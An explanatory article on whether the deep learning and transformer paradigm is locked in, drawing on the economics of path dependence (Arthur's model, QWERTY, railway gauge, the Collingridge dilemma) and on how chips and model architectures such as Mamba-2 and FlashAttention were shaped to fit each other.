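# Technical path dependence of the deep learning and scaling paradigm

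## What the deep learning and scaling paradigm is, and what being locked in would mean

Deep learning is a way of building software in which engineers choose the general shape of a large mathematical function and a training procedure fills in the details from examples, instead of engineers writing the program's rules themselves. In the scaling paradigm, developers make deep learning systems more capable largely by training them with more computation and more data. Nearly all the leading AI systems of 2026 come from this approach, and nearly all use variants of one design, the transformer, which researchers at Google published in 2017.

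This uniformity has two broad explanations, which can both be partly true. The approach may work better than its rivals, or it may persist because chips, software, skills and money have developed around it, so that an equally good rival would now struggle to get a fair test. The answer matters for AI safety because people cannot easily inspect the systems that deep learning produces, and some researchers would like to replace them with designs that people can read or check. Whether anyone could do so depends on which parts of the present approach are locked in, and how firmly.

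### How a large language model works

A neural network is a function with a very large number of adjustable values called weights. Its basic unit multiplies each input by a weight, adds up the results and applies a simple nonlinear function to the sum. Engineers arrange these units in layers, and each layer takes the previous layer's output as its input. "Deep" refers to the number of layers.

A new network has random weights and produces noise, and gradient descent improves it in small steps. The training program runs the network on an example and measures the error, L. For every weight w, it then calculates how steeply the error would rise or fall if that weight grew slightly, and shifts the weight a little in the direction that reduces the error. In symbols, w becomes w − η(∂L/∂w), where η sets the size of the step. Frontier models have billions of weights or more, and training repeats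 the adjustment a great many times. The final values come from this process rather than from a programmer, which is why people cannot work out the network's rules by reading them.

Language models work on tokens, which are words or fragments of words. In pretraining, the first and usually longest stage of training, the network learns to predict each token in a vast body of text from the tokens before it. The error on a prediction is −ln p, where p is the probability the model gave to the token that came next. The error is 0.69 when that probability is one half and 4.6 when it is one in a hundred.

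The transformer is one way to arrange the computations that predict the next token. It represents every token as a list of numbers and passes the lists through dozens of layers, each with two parts. The attention part moves information between tokens. For each token, it computes a score against every earlier token, converts the scores into shares that add up to one, and blends in information from each earlier token in proportion to its share. In "the nurse lost her key, so she called a locksmith", the list for "she" might take a large share from "nurse". The feed-forward part then processes each token's list separately. After the last layer, the model turns the last token's list into a probability for every possible next token.

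Full attention compares every token with every earlier one, so the computation it requires grows quickly with the length of the text. A text of n tokens contains n(n − 1)/2 such pairs, which is 499,500 for 1,000 tokens (about two pages) and 4,999,950,000 for 100,000 tokens (roughly a novel). The text is a hundred times longer, but the model makes about ten thousand times as many comparisons in every attention layer. Feed-forward computation grows only a hundredfold, so attention accounts for a modest share of the computation for a short message but can account for most of it for a long document.

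Designers have two main ways around this. Sparse attention lets each token draw on a selected subset of earlier tokens. With 2,000 selected per token, the novel needs about 200 million comparisons, about 25 times fewer than with full attention, not counting the work of selecting the tokens. A recurrent layer drops the comparisons and carries a fixed-size summary forward through the text, so each new token takes the same amount of computation however much text came before it. The summary may lose details that matter later. Hybrid models mix attention layers with recurrent ones.

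After pretraining, developers train the model further, often by reinforcement learning. The model produces answers, a grader (a person, another model, or a program that runs the code the model wrote) scores them, and the training procedure adjusts the weights to make high-scoring answers more likely. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), improvements increasingly come from this later training and from letting models compute for longer before they answer, though more computation in pretraining still helps. These are large changes in how developers make AI systems, but none of them requires replacing the transformer architecture.

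### Scaling laws

Developers spend so heavily on computation because they can predict part of the return. A scaling law is a fitted curve for how a model's error falls as its inputs grow. In its basic form,

L = E + aC^(−b)

where L is the average prediction error, C is the computation spent on training, and a and b are constants that researchers estimate from smaller runs. E is the error that no amount of computation would remove, since text is partly unpredictable: nobody can know for certain how a stranger will finish the sentence "my favourite colour is". Only the second term shrinks.

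The removable error shrinks slowly as computation grows. If b is 0.05, to take an illustrative value, doubling the computation cuts this error by about 3 per cent, and halving the error takes about a million times more computation. Small improvements in design can therefore save a lot of computation. An architecture that lowered the coefficient a by 10 per cent, with b still at 0.05, would match its rival with about one eighth of the computation.

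*An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025), Google DeepMind's plan for the safety of highly capable AI, recounts how the evidence for these curves built up. Work in 2017 found fairly smooth power laws in translation, language modelling and image classification. A larger study of language models in 2020 traced the trend across six orders of magnitude, and in 2022 another group revised the constants, which let developers train better models on the same budget. That revision illustrates that a scaling law is an empirical fit to particular models under a particular training recipe. A different architecture has its own curve, which costs money to measure.

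### Four things that could be locked in

"The paradigm" is too loose a term for discussing lock-in because it covers choices that can change separately, four of which matter most.

| What could be locked in | Example of a departure | What the departure can leave in place |
|---|---|---|
| Learning from data with neural networks | Programs whose rules people write by hand | Reliance on scale |
| Reliance on scale | Small models trained for narrow tasks | Neural networks, the transformer, full attention |
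| The transformer | Recurrent layers in place of all attention layers | Neural networks, reliance on scale |
| Full attention | Sparse attention in every layer | Neural networks, reliance on scale, the transformer |

One of these levels has sometimes changed while another stayed the same. IBM's Deep Blue, which beat the world chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, relied on scale without neural networks. It searched enormous numbers of positions and judged them largely by criteria that its engineers had designed. Computer vision kept neural networks but changed architecture. Convolutional networks, which scan an image for local patterns, led the field in the 2010s. According to Shah and colleagues, transformers overtook them only once researchers pretrained on far more than the roughly one million images of ImageNet, the standard collection of the time. The levels also interacted in this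 case, since growth in scale changed which architecture performed better.

In the table, hybrid models are best counted as partial departures at both of the lower levels. A network with three quarters of its attention layers replaced by recurrent ones is no longer a pure transformer, but its remaining attention layers may still compare every token with every earlier one.

Because the levels can change separately, evidence about one is of little use in judging another. A developer who adopts sparse attention shows that full attention was not locked in, but shows almost nothing about whether neural networks are. Similarly, the lack of any competitive system built from hand-written rules is not evidence that the transformer is the best network available.

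Google DeepMind's definition of the "current paradigm", published in April 2025, sits near the top of this scheme. Shah and colleagues define it as a suite of techniques that build on three ideas: scaling up computation and data, using learning and search to turn those inputs into capability, and developing algorithmic innovations that use the inputs more efficiently. The definition also includes the surrounding tools and agents. It does not mention the transformer, and under the third idea a new architecture counts as progress within the paradigm. The transformer arrived midway through the period from 2012 to 2023. Over that period, on one estimate the paper cites, the computation needed for a given level of language-modelling performance halved about every eight months.

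The paper gives two remote examples of developments that would fall outside the paradigm: systems that make minimal use of learning, and emulated people created by uploading human minds. A definition this broad suits a safety plan that has to survive changes of technique, but it is less useful for studying lock-in. The paper forecasts that the paradigm will last, partly because of its head start in money and expertise, and that forecast could come true in full even if every transformer disappeared.

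### Path dependence, lock-in and two kinds of cost

*Path Dependence*, Puffert's survey of the idea in economic history, defines path dependence as the dependence of outcomes on earlier outcomes and not only on present conditions. Puffert's main example is railway gauge. George Stephenson, the British engineer, had worked with rails 4 feet 8½ inches apart on coal tramways near Newcastle and used the same width for the first modern railways. Engineers since then have mostly favoured a broader gauge, but more than half of the world's railway routes use Stephenson's.

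A technology is path dependent when earlier choices change the cost or appeal of later ones. This is common and often harmless. Lock-in is the strong form, in which switching even to a better technology costs more than any one actor will pay. In *Why do we need social singularity?*, Jedlička (2026) similarly distinguishes steering a trajectory from making it hard to reverse, and counts architectures and training among the early choices that will shape later AI systems. However, the paper's AI examples concern release policies and content rules, so it supports the general idea better than any claim about transformers.

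The money an industry has already spent is not by itself a reason to keep its current design, although people often use it to explain lock-in. It is a sunk cost, which nobody can recover whichever design comes next. It does have an indirect effect, because equipment already paid for costs only its upkeep, and a replacement has to beat that. But this effect ends when the equipment wears out. Puffert points out that none of the early railways' original gauge-specific equipment is still running, yet the gauge is still in use.

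Switching costs, meaning whatever an actor must still spend to move to an alternative, kept railways on the same gauge. New wheels had to fit old track, new track had to fit old wheels, and a railway that changed alone could no longer exchange trains with its neighbours. *Network Effects and Switching Costs* (Klemperer, 2005) traces such costs to investments specific to one supplier that a buyer would have to duplicate for another. AI developers similarly invest in one design: they have low-level code tuned to it, years of experiments on how to train it, and chips chosen with it in mind. Chips also matter because of what the computer scientist Sara Hooker calls the hardware lottery, in which an idea wins because it suits the available hardware and software.

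An example shows the difference between the two costs. Suppose three developers have each spent a billion dollars on design A. Design B would save each of them 300 million dollars over the coming years, but someone must first spend 400 million on code and trial runs, after which all three could use the results. The money spent on A is gone whether or not they switch, so it should not affect the decision. They are locked in to A because no developer would spend 400 million to save 300 million, even though the three together would save 900 million. A developer might still pay for B if it could keep the design to itself and take customers from the others.

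The example also illustrates the main objection to the idea of lock-in. The economists Stan Liebowitz and Stephen Margolis argued that when a remedy would cost more than it would bring, the apparently inferior outcome is the most efficient one available. If the example had only one developer, they would be right, and staying with A would not be a mistake. With three, whether they are right depends on whether the developers can coordinate. The calculation also leaves out benefits to anyone else, such as the public's share of the benefit if B were easier to inspect.

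### The Collingridge dilemma

David Collingridge, a British scholar of technology policy, set out the classic version of the timing problem in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). To avoid a technology's harms, people must know about them and must still be able to change the technology. Early on, they can change it but don't know about the harms, and by the time they do, they can no longer change it. The position paper *If Innovation in AI Systematically Violates Fundamental Rights* (2025) quotes Collingridge's remark that "when change is easy, the need for it cannot be foreseen".

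Croy (1996), in *Collingridge and the Control of Educational Computer Technology*, describes Collingridge's example of the motor car. In 1908 the car's design was easy to change, but nobody could have predicted the effects of leaded petrol or the scale of air pollution. By the time these effects were clear, other technologies depended on the car, so changing it meant changing them too. The transformer fits this pattern fairly well. Its inventors presented it in 2017 as a method for machine translation, when choosing a different design would have been very easy. Few people then had reason to ask how anyone would inspect a transformer-based agent that writes and runs its own code.

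The dilemma is a tendency with exceptions. *The Social Control of Technology* treated nuclear power as a leading case, but the law review article *Social Control of Technological Risks* counts civil nuclear power as a success of risk management, because engineers could build in layers of redundancy and a few competent organisations ran the plants. The article finds control harder when a technology's capabilities are diffuse, expansive and weakly defined. That description fits general-purpose AI fairly well.

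Collingridge advised preferring decisions that are easy to correct, meaning that people can discover a mistake quickly and undo it cheaply. Croy objects that this flexibility costs money, and that someone who cannot foresee the harms cannot tell how much to spend on it. Croy proposes the more modest step of keeping some correctable options among those under development. For AI, that would mean continuing to fund a few alternative designs without first proving that the industry will need them.

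Genus and Stirling, in *Collingridge and the dilemma of control*, link what Collingridge called entrenchment to what economists call lock-in. They list signs that a technology is inflexible: long lead times, large units, high capital costs and dependence on specialised infrastructure. The data centres used to train frontier models have all of these. The models are easier to change, because developers train successors every year or so and can alter the architecture each time, within the limits set by the chips and software. By these criteria, full attention should be the easiest of the four levels to change, and learning from data with neural networks the hardest.

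## How early adoption can fix a technology in place

George Stephenson's railway gauge spread because each new line benefited from matching its neighbours. The economist W. Brian Arthur built a simple mathematical model of this kind of process. *On Competing Technologies and Historical Small Events* (1983) set out the model in draft, and *Competing Technologies, Increasing Returns, and Lock-In by Historical Events* (1989) made it famous. In the model, a chance early lead can decide which of two technologies everyone ends up using, even though every adopter chooses sensibly. The conditions that allow this are also the ones to look for in AI.

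### Arthur's model

Two new technologies, A and B, compete to replace an old one. People choose between them one at a time, as their old equipment wears out, and keep what they choose. Half of them, the R-agents, naturally prefer A, and the other half, the S-agents, prefer B. They choose in random order. Nobody owns either technology, so nobody can cut its price or promote it.

An adopter's payoff has a fixed part, which reflects natural preference, and a part that grows with the number of people who have already made the same choice. If n_A people have chosen A so far and n_B have chosen B, the payoffs are:

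| | Payoff from A | Payoff from B |
|---|---|---|
| R-agent | a_R + r·n_A | b_R + r·n_B |
| S-agent | a_S + s·n_A | b_S + s·n_B |

Here a_R is larger than b_R, and b_S is larger than a_S. The positive numbers r and s are the amounts that each earlier adopter adds to the payoff. Economists call this pattern increasing returns to adoption.

At first everyone follows their natural preference. An S-agent abandons B when A pays more, which happens when

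a_S + s·n_A > b_S + s·n_B

Subtracting a_S and s·n_B from both sides and dividing by s gives

n_A − n_B > (b_S − a_S)/s

The left side is A's lead, and the right side is the strength of the S-agents' preference for B divided by the value of one extra adopter. Once the lead exceeds this ratio, S-agents choose A, and so do R-agents, who already preferred it. Each new arrival then widens the lead, so nobody has a reason to choose B again. Likewise, everyone chooses B once its lead exceeds (a_R − b_R)/r.

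In Puffert's numerical version, before anyone has adopted, each person would get 10 from the technology they prefer and 8 from the other. Every earlier adopter of a technology adds 0.1 to its value. The preference is worth 2, so the barrier is a lead of 2/0.1 = 20 adopters. With 80 people on A and 60 on B, an S-agent, who prefers B, would get 16 from either, and one more adopter of A would make A the better choice.

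Between the two barriers, the lead moves like a running count of coin tosses, up one when an R-agent arrives and down one when an S-agent does. A run of about forty agents of the same type would carry it over a barrier from any starting point. Such a run is very unlikely in any given stretch, but its probability never shrinks, so with unlimited arrivals the lead must eventually cross a barrier. In this example, crossing takes a little over 400 adopters on average. Each technology starts with an even chance of winning, but an early lead of ten raises A's chance to about three quarters.

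Preferences still affect the odds. If the S-agents' preference for B were worth only 1, A would need a lead of 10 and B would still need 20, so A would win about two times in three. An observer who knew everyone's preferences could calculate these odds but not predict the winner.

Lock-in depends on increasing returns as well as randomness. Arthur contrasts the model with hydroelectric power, where builders use the best dam sites first and each new dam makes the next less attractive. With diminishing returns like these, later adopters tend to choose whichever technology is behind, and the market settles near an even split. With increasing returns, small subsidies soon stop changing adopters' choices. In the numerical example, a subsidy of just over 1 would get an S-agent to choose B when A leads by 30, but it would take more than 8 when A leads by 100.

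### When the losing technology would have been better

In the version above, neither technology is better for everyone. Arthur also considered a case in which all adopters are alike and B starts out worse but improves faster. After n adoptions, A gives the next adopter a benefit of 10 + 0.1n, and B gives 4 + 0.3n, where n counts earlier adoptions of that technology. The first adopter compares 10 with 4 and chooses A. The second compares 10.1 with 4 and also chooses A. Each later adopter does the same, so B is never adopted.

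B's payoff would have matched A's at 30 adoptions and exceeded it from then on. If each person keeps the payoff available when they arrived, 100 adopters of A receive 1,495 in total, but 100 adopters of B would have received 1,885. B gives the higher total whenever more than 61 people adopt.

Liebowitz and Margolis pointed out in *Path Dependence, Lock-In, and History* (1995) that an owner of B could have prevented this outcome by paying people to adopt it early and recovering the money from later adopters. With these numbers, subsidies totalling 63 would cover the first twenty adopters, after which people would choose B without a subsidy. That is far less than the extra 390 that B would bring a hundred adopters. If 50 people had already chosen A, the subsidies would have to total about 207. Both figures assume that the owner of B knows how fast it will improve and that nobody pays people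 to choose A.

### Where increasing returns come from

Arthur stresses learning most among the sources of increasing returns to adoption. As people use a technology, they find its faults, and later versions are better. Supersonic aircraft, for example, improved quickly once designs had flown. Economies of scale instead lower the cost of each unit, because a factory that makes more units spreads its fixed costs over more of them.

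Complementary products can have the same effect. Video rental shops stocked more films for VHS, the home video format with more users, which gave new buyers a reason to choose VHS over its rival, Betamax. But according to research that Puffert reviews, the rental market emerged only after VHS had a strong lead. Rentals therefore help explain why Betamax disappeared, but not why it fell behind. The same research found that before that, manufacturers and distributors backed VHS because they saw others backing it and concluded that it would win.

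Shared expertise matters most in research. Mabrok (2026), in *The Non-Optimality of Scientific Knowledge*, describes how doctoral students spend years mastering established methods and then have strong reasons to keep using them, even if better ones exist. Funders add to those reasons by asking for preliminary results, which are easier to produce with familiar methods. Mabrok offers historical examples but no measurements, so the paper shows how expertise could keep a field using established methods, but not how strong the effect is. *Expert Assessment* (2025), a study of AI's environmental risks, applies the same idea to the transformer and notes that a widely used design shapes industry standards, teaching and research priorities.

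Falling costs are weak evidence of lock-in. Margolis argues that many new technologies get cheaper mainly because of rapid technical progress, not because more people use them. Adoption can lock in a technology only if it causes the improvement and the improvement favours that technology over its rivals. A chip that speeds up every design equally, for example, gives no design an advantage.

For one technology to become fixed in place, the benefits of adoption also have to keep growing until they exceed adopters' natural preferences. If the benefits levelled off at 1.5 in Puffert's example, they could never outweigh a natural preference worth 2, and both technologies would survive.

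### The keyboard dispute

The best-known example of lock-in is the QWERTY keyboard. David (1985), in *Clio and the Economics of QWERTY*, traces the layout to Christopher Sholes, a Milwaukee printer who rearranged the keys of an early typewriter so that its type bars would jam less often. Remington began making the machine in 1873. At the start of the 1880s the United States had little more than 5,000 QWERTY typewriters, and inventors were already building machines without the jamming problem. Some used a layout called "Ideal", whose main row held ten letters that can spell over 70 per cent of English words. Even so, between 1895 and 1905 the main makers of these rival machines began to offer QWERTY as well.

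David's explanation is touch typing, which appeared in the late 1880s and was taught on Remington's layout. Offices bought machines that trained typists could use, and new typists learned the layout that offices had. Manufacturers could change a keyboard cheaply, but typists could not easily retrain, so manufacturers adapted their machines to the typists. David concluded that the industry had standardised too early on "the wrong system". The evidence for this included wartime US Navy experiments, in which typists who switched to the Dvorak keyboard of 1932 repaid the cost of retraining within ten days.

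Liebowitz and Margolis (1990), in *The Fable of the Keys*, replied that there was virtually no evidence that QWERTY was inferior. They described their search for the Navy report in *Typing Errors* (Reason, 1996). The Navy had retrained 14 typists on Dvorak keyboards, and their average speed rose from 32 to 56 words a minute in 83 hours. Another 18 typists, who started at 29 words a minute, practised on QWERTY and improved by 28 per cent. The report calculated the Dvorak group's gain from single first and last tests, but the QWERTY group's gain from averages of four tests. Liebowitz and Margolis calculated that averaging the first four tests alone cut the QWERTY group's measured gain by almost half. August Dvorak owned the patent on his keyboard and was the Navy's leading expert on such studies. According to Earle Strong, a later researcher, Dvorak ran the experiment himself.

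Strong conducted a more careful trial for the US government's General Services Administration in the 1950s. Ten typists needed well over 25 days of practice, at four hours a day, to regain their old speed on Dvorak keyboards. When they continued training alongside ten typists of similar skill who practised on QWERTY, the QWERTY group improved faster. The trial's design is useful beyond typewriters because it compared switching with putting the same effort into the established technology, rather than with doing nothing.

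Liebowitz and Margolis's reply weakens the claim that QWERTY is much worse than the alternatives more than the claim that history selected it. They showed that typists on other keyboards also won speed contests, but Puffert notes that they never addressed David's argument about typing teachers. They suggested that rival manufacturers could have trained typists themselves, but didn't show that any did so when it mattered. The ergonomics expert Donald Norman estimates that QWERTY is about 10 per cent less efficient than the alternatives, and the studies that Liebowitz and Margolis cite found a gap of at most 6 per cent. QWERTY may well have won by chance, but the loss in efficiency looks too small to justify retraining the world's typists.

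### Three degrees of path dependence

Liebowitz and Margolis (1995) separate three claims that people often treat as one, and illustrate them with hypothetical versions of the contest between VHS and Betamax.

In first-degree path dependence, an early choice persists but does no harm, as would be the case if VHS and Betamax were equally good and buyers happened to settle on VHS. In second-degree path dependence, the choice turns out to be worse, but nobody could have known at the time. Betamax might, for example, have later developed advantages that early buyers could not have foreseen. In third-degree path dependence, people know enough to choose better and have a feasible way to do so, but do not. For instance, most buyers might have preferred Betamax while each wrongly believed that the others wanted VHS. Liebowitz and Margolis themselves think that VHS deserved to win, because its larger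 cassette allowed a better combination of picture quality and playing time.

They doubt that third-degree cases are common, because such a case requires that someone knows the other technology is better, that most adopters see little beyond their own immediate payoff, and that the person who knows fails to find a way to profit from it. Puffert replies that poor foresight is normal with new technologies and that second-degree cases can be very costly.

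Puffert's strongest example is the small coal wagon, which British railways used until the middle of the twentieth century. The historian Peter Scott estimated that replacing the wagons and the facilities built around them would have cut railway operating costs by about 56 per cent and earned society a return of about 24 per cent. But collieries owned many of the wagons, the law obliged railways to carry them or compensate the owners, and a railway would save little until most of the wagons had been replaced. Replacement came only after the government nationalised the coal and railway industries following the Second World War.

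Whether this was an avoidable error depends on which alternatives count as feasible. Liebowitz and Margolis would include the cost of getting everyone to agree, but part of that cost came from rules about ownership and compensation, which a government could change. The railways may have been right to keep their wagons under the existing rules, even if Parliament was wrong to keep those rules. Scott did not estimate what it would have cost to change the rules earlier, so it remains unclear whether the error was avoidable.

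### Four tests for AI

Several writers describe AI in these terms. *A narrowing of AI research?* (2020) outlines a sequence in which a powerful but flawed design gains momentum, researchers explore fewer alternatives, and people regret the result once they see all its drawbacks. *Should attention be all we need?* (2022) calls the machine learning community "extremely path dependent". Its example is a researcher who tries to build an image classifier with Bayesian statistics instead of neural networks and finds far less software, intuition and help. *When Digitalization Transforms Itself* (2026) describes better hardware, larger models, growing demand and expanding software as reinforcing one another.

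These accounts make lock-in plausible, but a better design would also gain momentum and attract software and skilled people. Distinguishing lock-in from superiority requires asking whether returns increase with adoption, whether a better alternative exists, whether anyone could have known it was better, and whether switching would be worthwhile if sunk costs were ignored.

The transformer has increasing returns in the relevant sense only if using it improves it more than it improves its rivals. Experience with a training recipe that works only for the transformer would count, but more training text would not, because any architecture can use it. Lock-in should be weaker among AI developers than among the adopters in Arthur's model, because AI developers are few and large, choose again with each new model, and can combine two designs in one network.

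Comparing today's products is not enough to find a better alternative. In Arthur's second example, B looks far worse at the start but would be better after 30 adoptions. Robin Cowan made a similar argument about nuclear reactors, and the same difficulty arises with rival architectures because some have been developed more than others. Scaling laws help somewhat by letting researchers compare how quickly two designs improve as computation grows, but they do not capture what years of engineering might add to the less familiar design.

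If nobody in 2017 could have foreseen a better design than the transformer, adopting it was at worst a case of second-degree path dependence. Staying with it could still become an avoidable error if developers later learned of a better design and had a feasible way to adopt it. What developers know now matters more for current decisions than whether the original choice was reasonable.

The condition for a switch to pay, given in *QWERTY, Lock-In and Path Dependence*, is that the present value of the gain exceeds the switching cost. A gain of g a year for T years, at an interest rate i, is worth

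g[1 − (1 + i)^(−T)]/i

today. Suppose a new architecture would save a developer 100 million dollars a year and cost 400 million to adopt. At 10 per cent interest, four years of savings are worth about 317 million and six years about 436 million, so the switch pays only if the advantage lasts well beyond five years. In a field where designs change quickly, a developer may reasonably doubt that it will. The saving should also be measured against a transformer that the developer has spent the same 400 million improving, as in Strong's typing trial.

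## Chips and model designs shaped to fit each other

A new architecture costs more to adopt if it runs slowly on the chips that developers already own. Frontier developers train and run their models mostly on graphics processing units (GPUs), mainly Nvidia's, and on Google's tensor processing units (TPUs). Chip engineers have designed these processors to suit the neural networks in use at the time, and researchers have designed their networks to suit the processors. This mutual adaptation is a source of what Arthur calls increasing returns. It can lock in the transformer only if the resulting chips help the transformer more than they help competing architectures.

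### The hardware lottery

Hooker (2020) argues in *The Hardware Lottery* that the available hardware and software have often determined which research ideas succeed, regardless of their merit. An early case is Charles Babbage's Analytical Engine of 1837, a design for a programmable computer. Babbage never built it, partly because he had difficulty making precise enough parts, and engineers had to rediscover its main ideas a century later.

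Hooker's main example is deep learning. Researchers invented backpropagation, the procedure that works out how each weight affects the error, in 1963, reinvented it twice, and combined it with convolutional networks in 1989. Deep learning became widely accepted only decades later. Hooker largely blames the delay on the central processing unit (CPU), the general-purpose chip then in use. CPUs carried out instructions one at a time and fetched data through a single narrow channel, whereas neural networks need huge numbers of simple multiplications that can run in parallel. Engineers built some parallel machines in the 1980s and early 1990s, but most suited logic programming, which was then central to AI. Without a consumer market, their makers could not afford to keep improving them.

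GPUs, which were developed for video games and animation, ended the delay. They perform many simple calculations at once, and in the 2000s researchers began to train neural networks on them. Hooker compares two experiments. In 2012, Google used 16,000 CPU cores to train a network that recognised cats. Hooker says a 2013 paper achieved the same result with two CPU cores and four GPUs. That paper describes a cluster of three such machines, so the team probably used closer to twelve GPUs, which hardly weakens the comparison.

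Babbage's engine is a weak example of lock-in because it did not lose to an established rival; nobody could build any machine of the kind. Neural networks are a better example because money went to computers designed for a competing approach. But the networks also lacked data (ImageNet dates from 2009), and the computation they needed would have been expensive on any chip of 1989. Nobody knows how much of the delay came from hardware that suited other ideas, and Hooker concedes that it is hard to know whether an idea would have succeeded on different hardware.

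Hooker argues that specialised chips now make it more expensive to leave the main path of research. While general-purpose processors were improving quickly, every program got faster. As that progress slowed, chip makers turned to circuits for particular calculations, which speed up only the programs that rely on those calculations. In 2020 a new chip typically cost 30 to 80 million dollars and took two to three years to develop, and it made commercial sense only if it would stay in use for more than three years. Chip makers therefore design for models that already have customers.

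### Operations per byte

A chip must fetch numbers from memory before it can calculate with them, and fetching often takes longer than calculating. Arithmetic intensity is the number of operations a computation performs for each byte it moves to or from memory.

Consider the product of two n-by-n matrices, which are square tables of numbers. Each of the n² entries in the result takes n multiplications and about n additions, so the whole product takes about 2n³ operations. A 16-bit number occupies 2 bytes. Reading both matrices and writing the result therefore moves 3n² × 2 = 6n² bytes, if the chip fetches each number only once. The intensity is

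2n³/6n² = n/3

It rises with n because the chip uses each number it fetches n times.

A simple recurrent layer behaves very differently. Suppose it keeps a list of n numbers, h, and updates every entry at each token by the rule

h_t = a_t·h_(t−1) + x_t

Here x_t is the new input and a_t sets how much of the old value is kept. Each entry takes one multiplication and one addition. If the chip still holds the old value, it reads a_t and x_t and writes h_t, a total of three numbers, or 6 bytes. The intensity is therefore 2/6 = 1/3 operation per byte, regardless of the layer's size.

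The intensity needed depends on the chip. Nvidia's B200, which many AI data centres use, has two pieces of silicon that can each perform about 1,250 trillion 16-bit operations a second, according to the chip start-up Etched. Together they can perform about 2,500 trillion, while the chip can move about 8 trillion bytes a second to and from its main memory. It therefore needs about 310 operations per byte to keep its arithmetic circuits busy. The older H200 needs about 206.

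| Computation, with 16-bit numbers | Operations | Bytes moved | Operations per byte |
|---|---|---|---|
| Product of two 4,096-by-4,096 matrices | 137 billion | 101 million | 1,365 |
| Product of two 4-by-4 matrices | 128 | 96 | 1.3 |
| One 4,096-by-4,096 matrix applied to a single list | 34 million | 34 million | 1.0 |
| One step of the recurrence on 4,096 entries | 8,192 | 24,576 | 0.33 |

A matrix product passes the B200's threshold once n exceeds about 940, but the recurrence stays below it at any size because it performs only a third of an operation per byte. This limits the chip to fewer than 3 trillion operations a second, or about 0.1 per cent of its capacity.

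The recurrence can still be fast despite its low arithmetic intensity, because it needs far fewer operations. But an architecture that cuts the arithmetic a hundredfold may save no time if the chip then spends nearly all its time waiting for data. A researcher who counts only operations will overestimate how fast such a design runs.

A chip's speed also depends on the type of operation. Nvidia's H100, the chip before the H200, can perform about 989 trillion 16-bit operations a second in its matrix multiplication circuits, but only about 67 trillion 32-bit operations a second in its general-purpose circuits. A model design whose work can't be done as matrix multiplication therefore can't use most of the chip's speed, even if it keeps its data near the processing circuits.

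### How researchers fitted models to the chips

Capsule networks are an early example of a design that fitted GPUs and TPUs badly. They were image classifiers of the late 2010s that aimed to recognise an object and its orientation together, which convolutional networks do poorly. One version replaced single weights with 4-by-4 matrices. In 2019, Paul Barham and Michael Isard of Google described how hard it was to make these networks run fast. Hooker recounts that the networks ran reasonably well on CPUs, but their performance collapsed on GPUs and TPUs.

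Barham and Isard traced much of the problem to missing kernels, the low-level programs that perform one operation efficiently on a particular chip. Good kernels existed for standard layers, but researchers had to rearrange the capsules' data to use them, which was very inefficient. The case shows that an unusual design may not be tested fairly. Even with good kernels, capsule networks might not have outperformed convolutional networks, or the transformers that later overtook both.

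Mamba, a recurrent rival to the transformer, developed differently because its designers changed the architecture to suit the chips. Albert Gu and Tri Dao released Mamba in late 2023. At each token, every channel of the model (one position in the token's list of numbers) updates a small state, and each entry of the state fades at its own rate. Their code already kept the states in fast memory on the chip, which avoided most of the traffic to main memory, but it could not use the chip's matrix circuits for the state updates.

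Mamba-2, which Dao and Gu published in 2024, gives a whole group of channels a single fading rate at each token. The influence of an earlier token s on a later token t is then

(C_t · B_s) × (a_(s+1) × … × a_t)

where B_s is a short list that controls what token s writes into the state, C_t is one that controls what token t reads from it, and the a's are the fading rates in between. Suppose B is (3, 1), C is (1, 2) and the state fades by half. The influence is 0.5 × (1×3 + 2×1) = 2.5. Because the fading rate stands outside the brackets, the chip can compute all the C · B terms for many pairs of tokens as one matrix product and apply the fading afterwards.

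In the original Mamba, the two entries might fade at rates of 0.5 and 0.9, so the rates are inside the sum 0.5×3 + 0.9×2 = 3.3. The rates also differ from channel to channel, so the channels in a group cannot share a single table of products.

If Mamba-2 computed the table for an entire text, computation would grow with the square of the text's length, as in full attention. Instead, it computes the table within short chunks and passes the state from one chunk to the next. Dao and Gu measured the new layer as two to eight times faster than Mamba's, which let them use much larger states, but they had to give up the separate fading rates. Speed is now less of a reason to prefer transformers, though this doesn't settle whether Mamba-2 matches them in quality. Gated linear attention, a related design released a few months before Mamba-2, kept finer control over fading while doing most of its computation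 as matrix products, so a fast algorithm doesn't necessarily require Mamba-2's restriction on fading rates.

Transformers also had to be adapted to the chips. Attention computes a table of scores between tokens, and early code wrote this table to main memory and read it back several times. FlashAttention, which Dao and colleagues introduced in 2022, processes the table in tiles small enough to stay on the chip and recalculates some values instead of storing them. In one test on a model of the GPT-2 family, operations rose from 67 to 75 billion, but memory traffic fell from 40 to 4.4 billion bytes, which raised the operations per byte from under 2 to about 17. The running time fell from 42 to 7 milliseconds. FlashAttention gives the same output as standard attention, so any transformer could run faster without a change to its architecture.

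*Beyond Moore's Law* (Yazdanbakhsh, 2025) cites FlashAttention and bfloat16, a 16-bit number format that TPUs support, as examples of designing software and hardware together. Their consequences for lock-in differ because bfloat16 speeds up nearly every kind of neural network, while FlashAttention speeds up attention specifically and so raises the standard that a replacement for attention has to meet.

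DeepSeek, a Chinese AI developer, designed its Native Sparse Attention of 2025 around how chips read memory. If the tokens that sparse attention selects were scattered through the text, the chip would have to make many small, inefficient reads. Native Sparse Attention therefore selects whole blocks of 64 consecutive tokens, and groups of attention heads (parallel copies of the attention calculation) share the same blocks. The drawback is that the chip has to fetch all 64 tokens even when only one is relevant. On texts of 64,000 tokens, DeepSeek measured a speed-up over full attention of up to nine times when the model processes text, and up to six times in the backward pass, which calculates the weight changes.

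### Chips for transformers, and for a single model

Chip makers have also adapted their chips to models. Nvidia's H100 of 2022 introduced the Transformer Engine, which runs layers with 8-bit numbers where this doesn't lose much accuracy. Despite the name, other networks made of matrix products can use it. Nvidia made a change more specific to attention in Blackwell Ultra, the 2025 update of the B200's generation. It doubled the speed of the exponential calculations in softmax, the step that turns attention scores into shares. A network without attention layers has much less use for fast exponentials.

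Circuits for such steps take up space that could hold more matrix circuits. *LENS* (Liu, Ullah and Kumar, 2026) gives figures for a transformer accelerator that other engineers built on a reprogrammable chip. One softmax unit and two units for layer normalisation, which keeps the numbers in a suitable range, used about 1.5 times as many dedicated arithmetic blocks as one matrix unit, but only 13 per cent as much general logic. These steps account for a small fraction of a transformer's computation.

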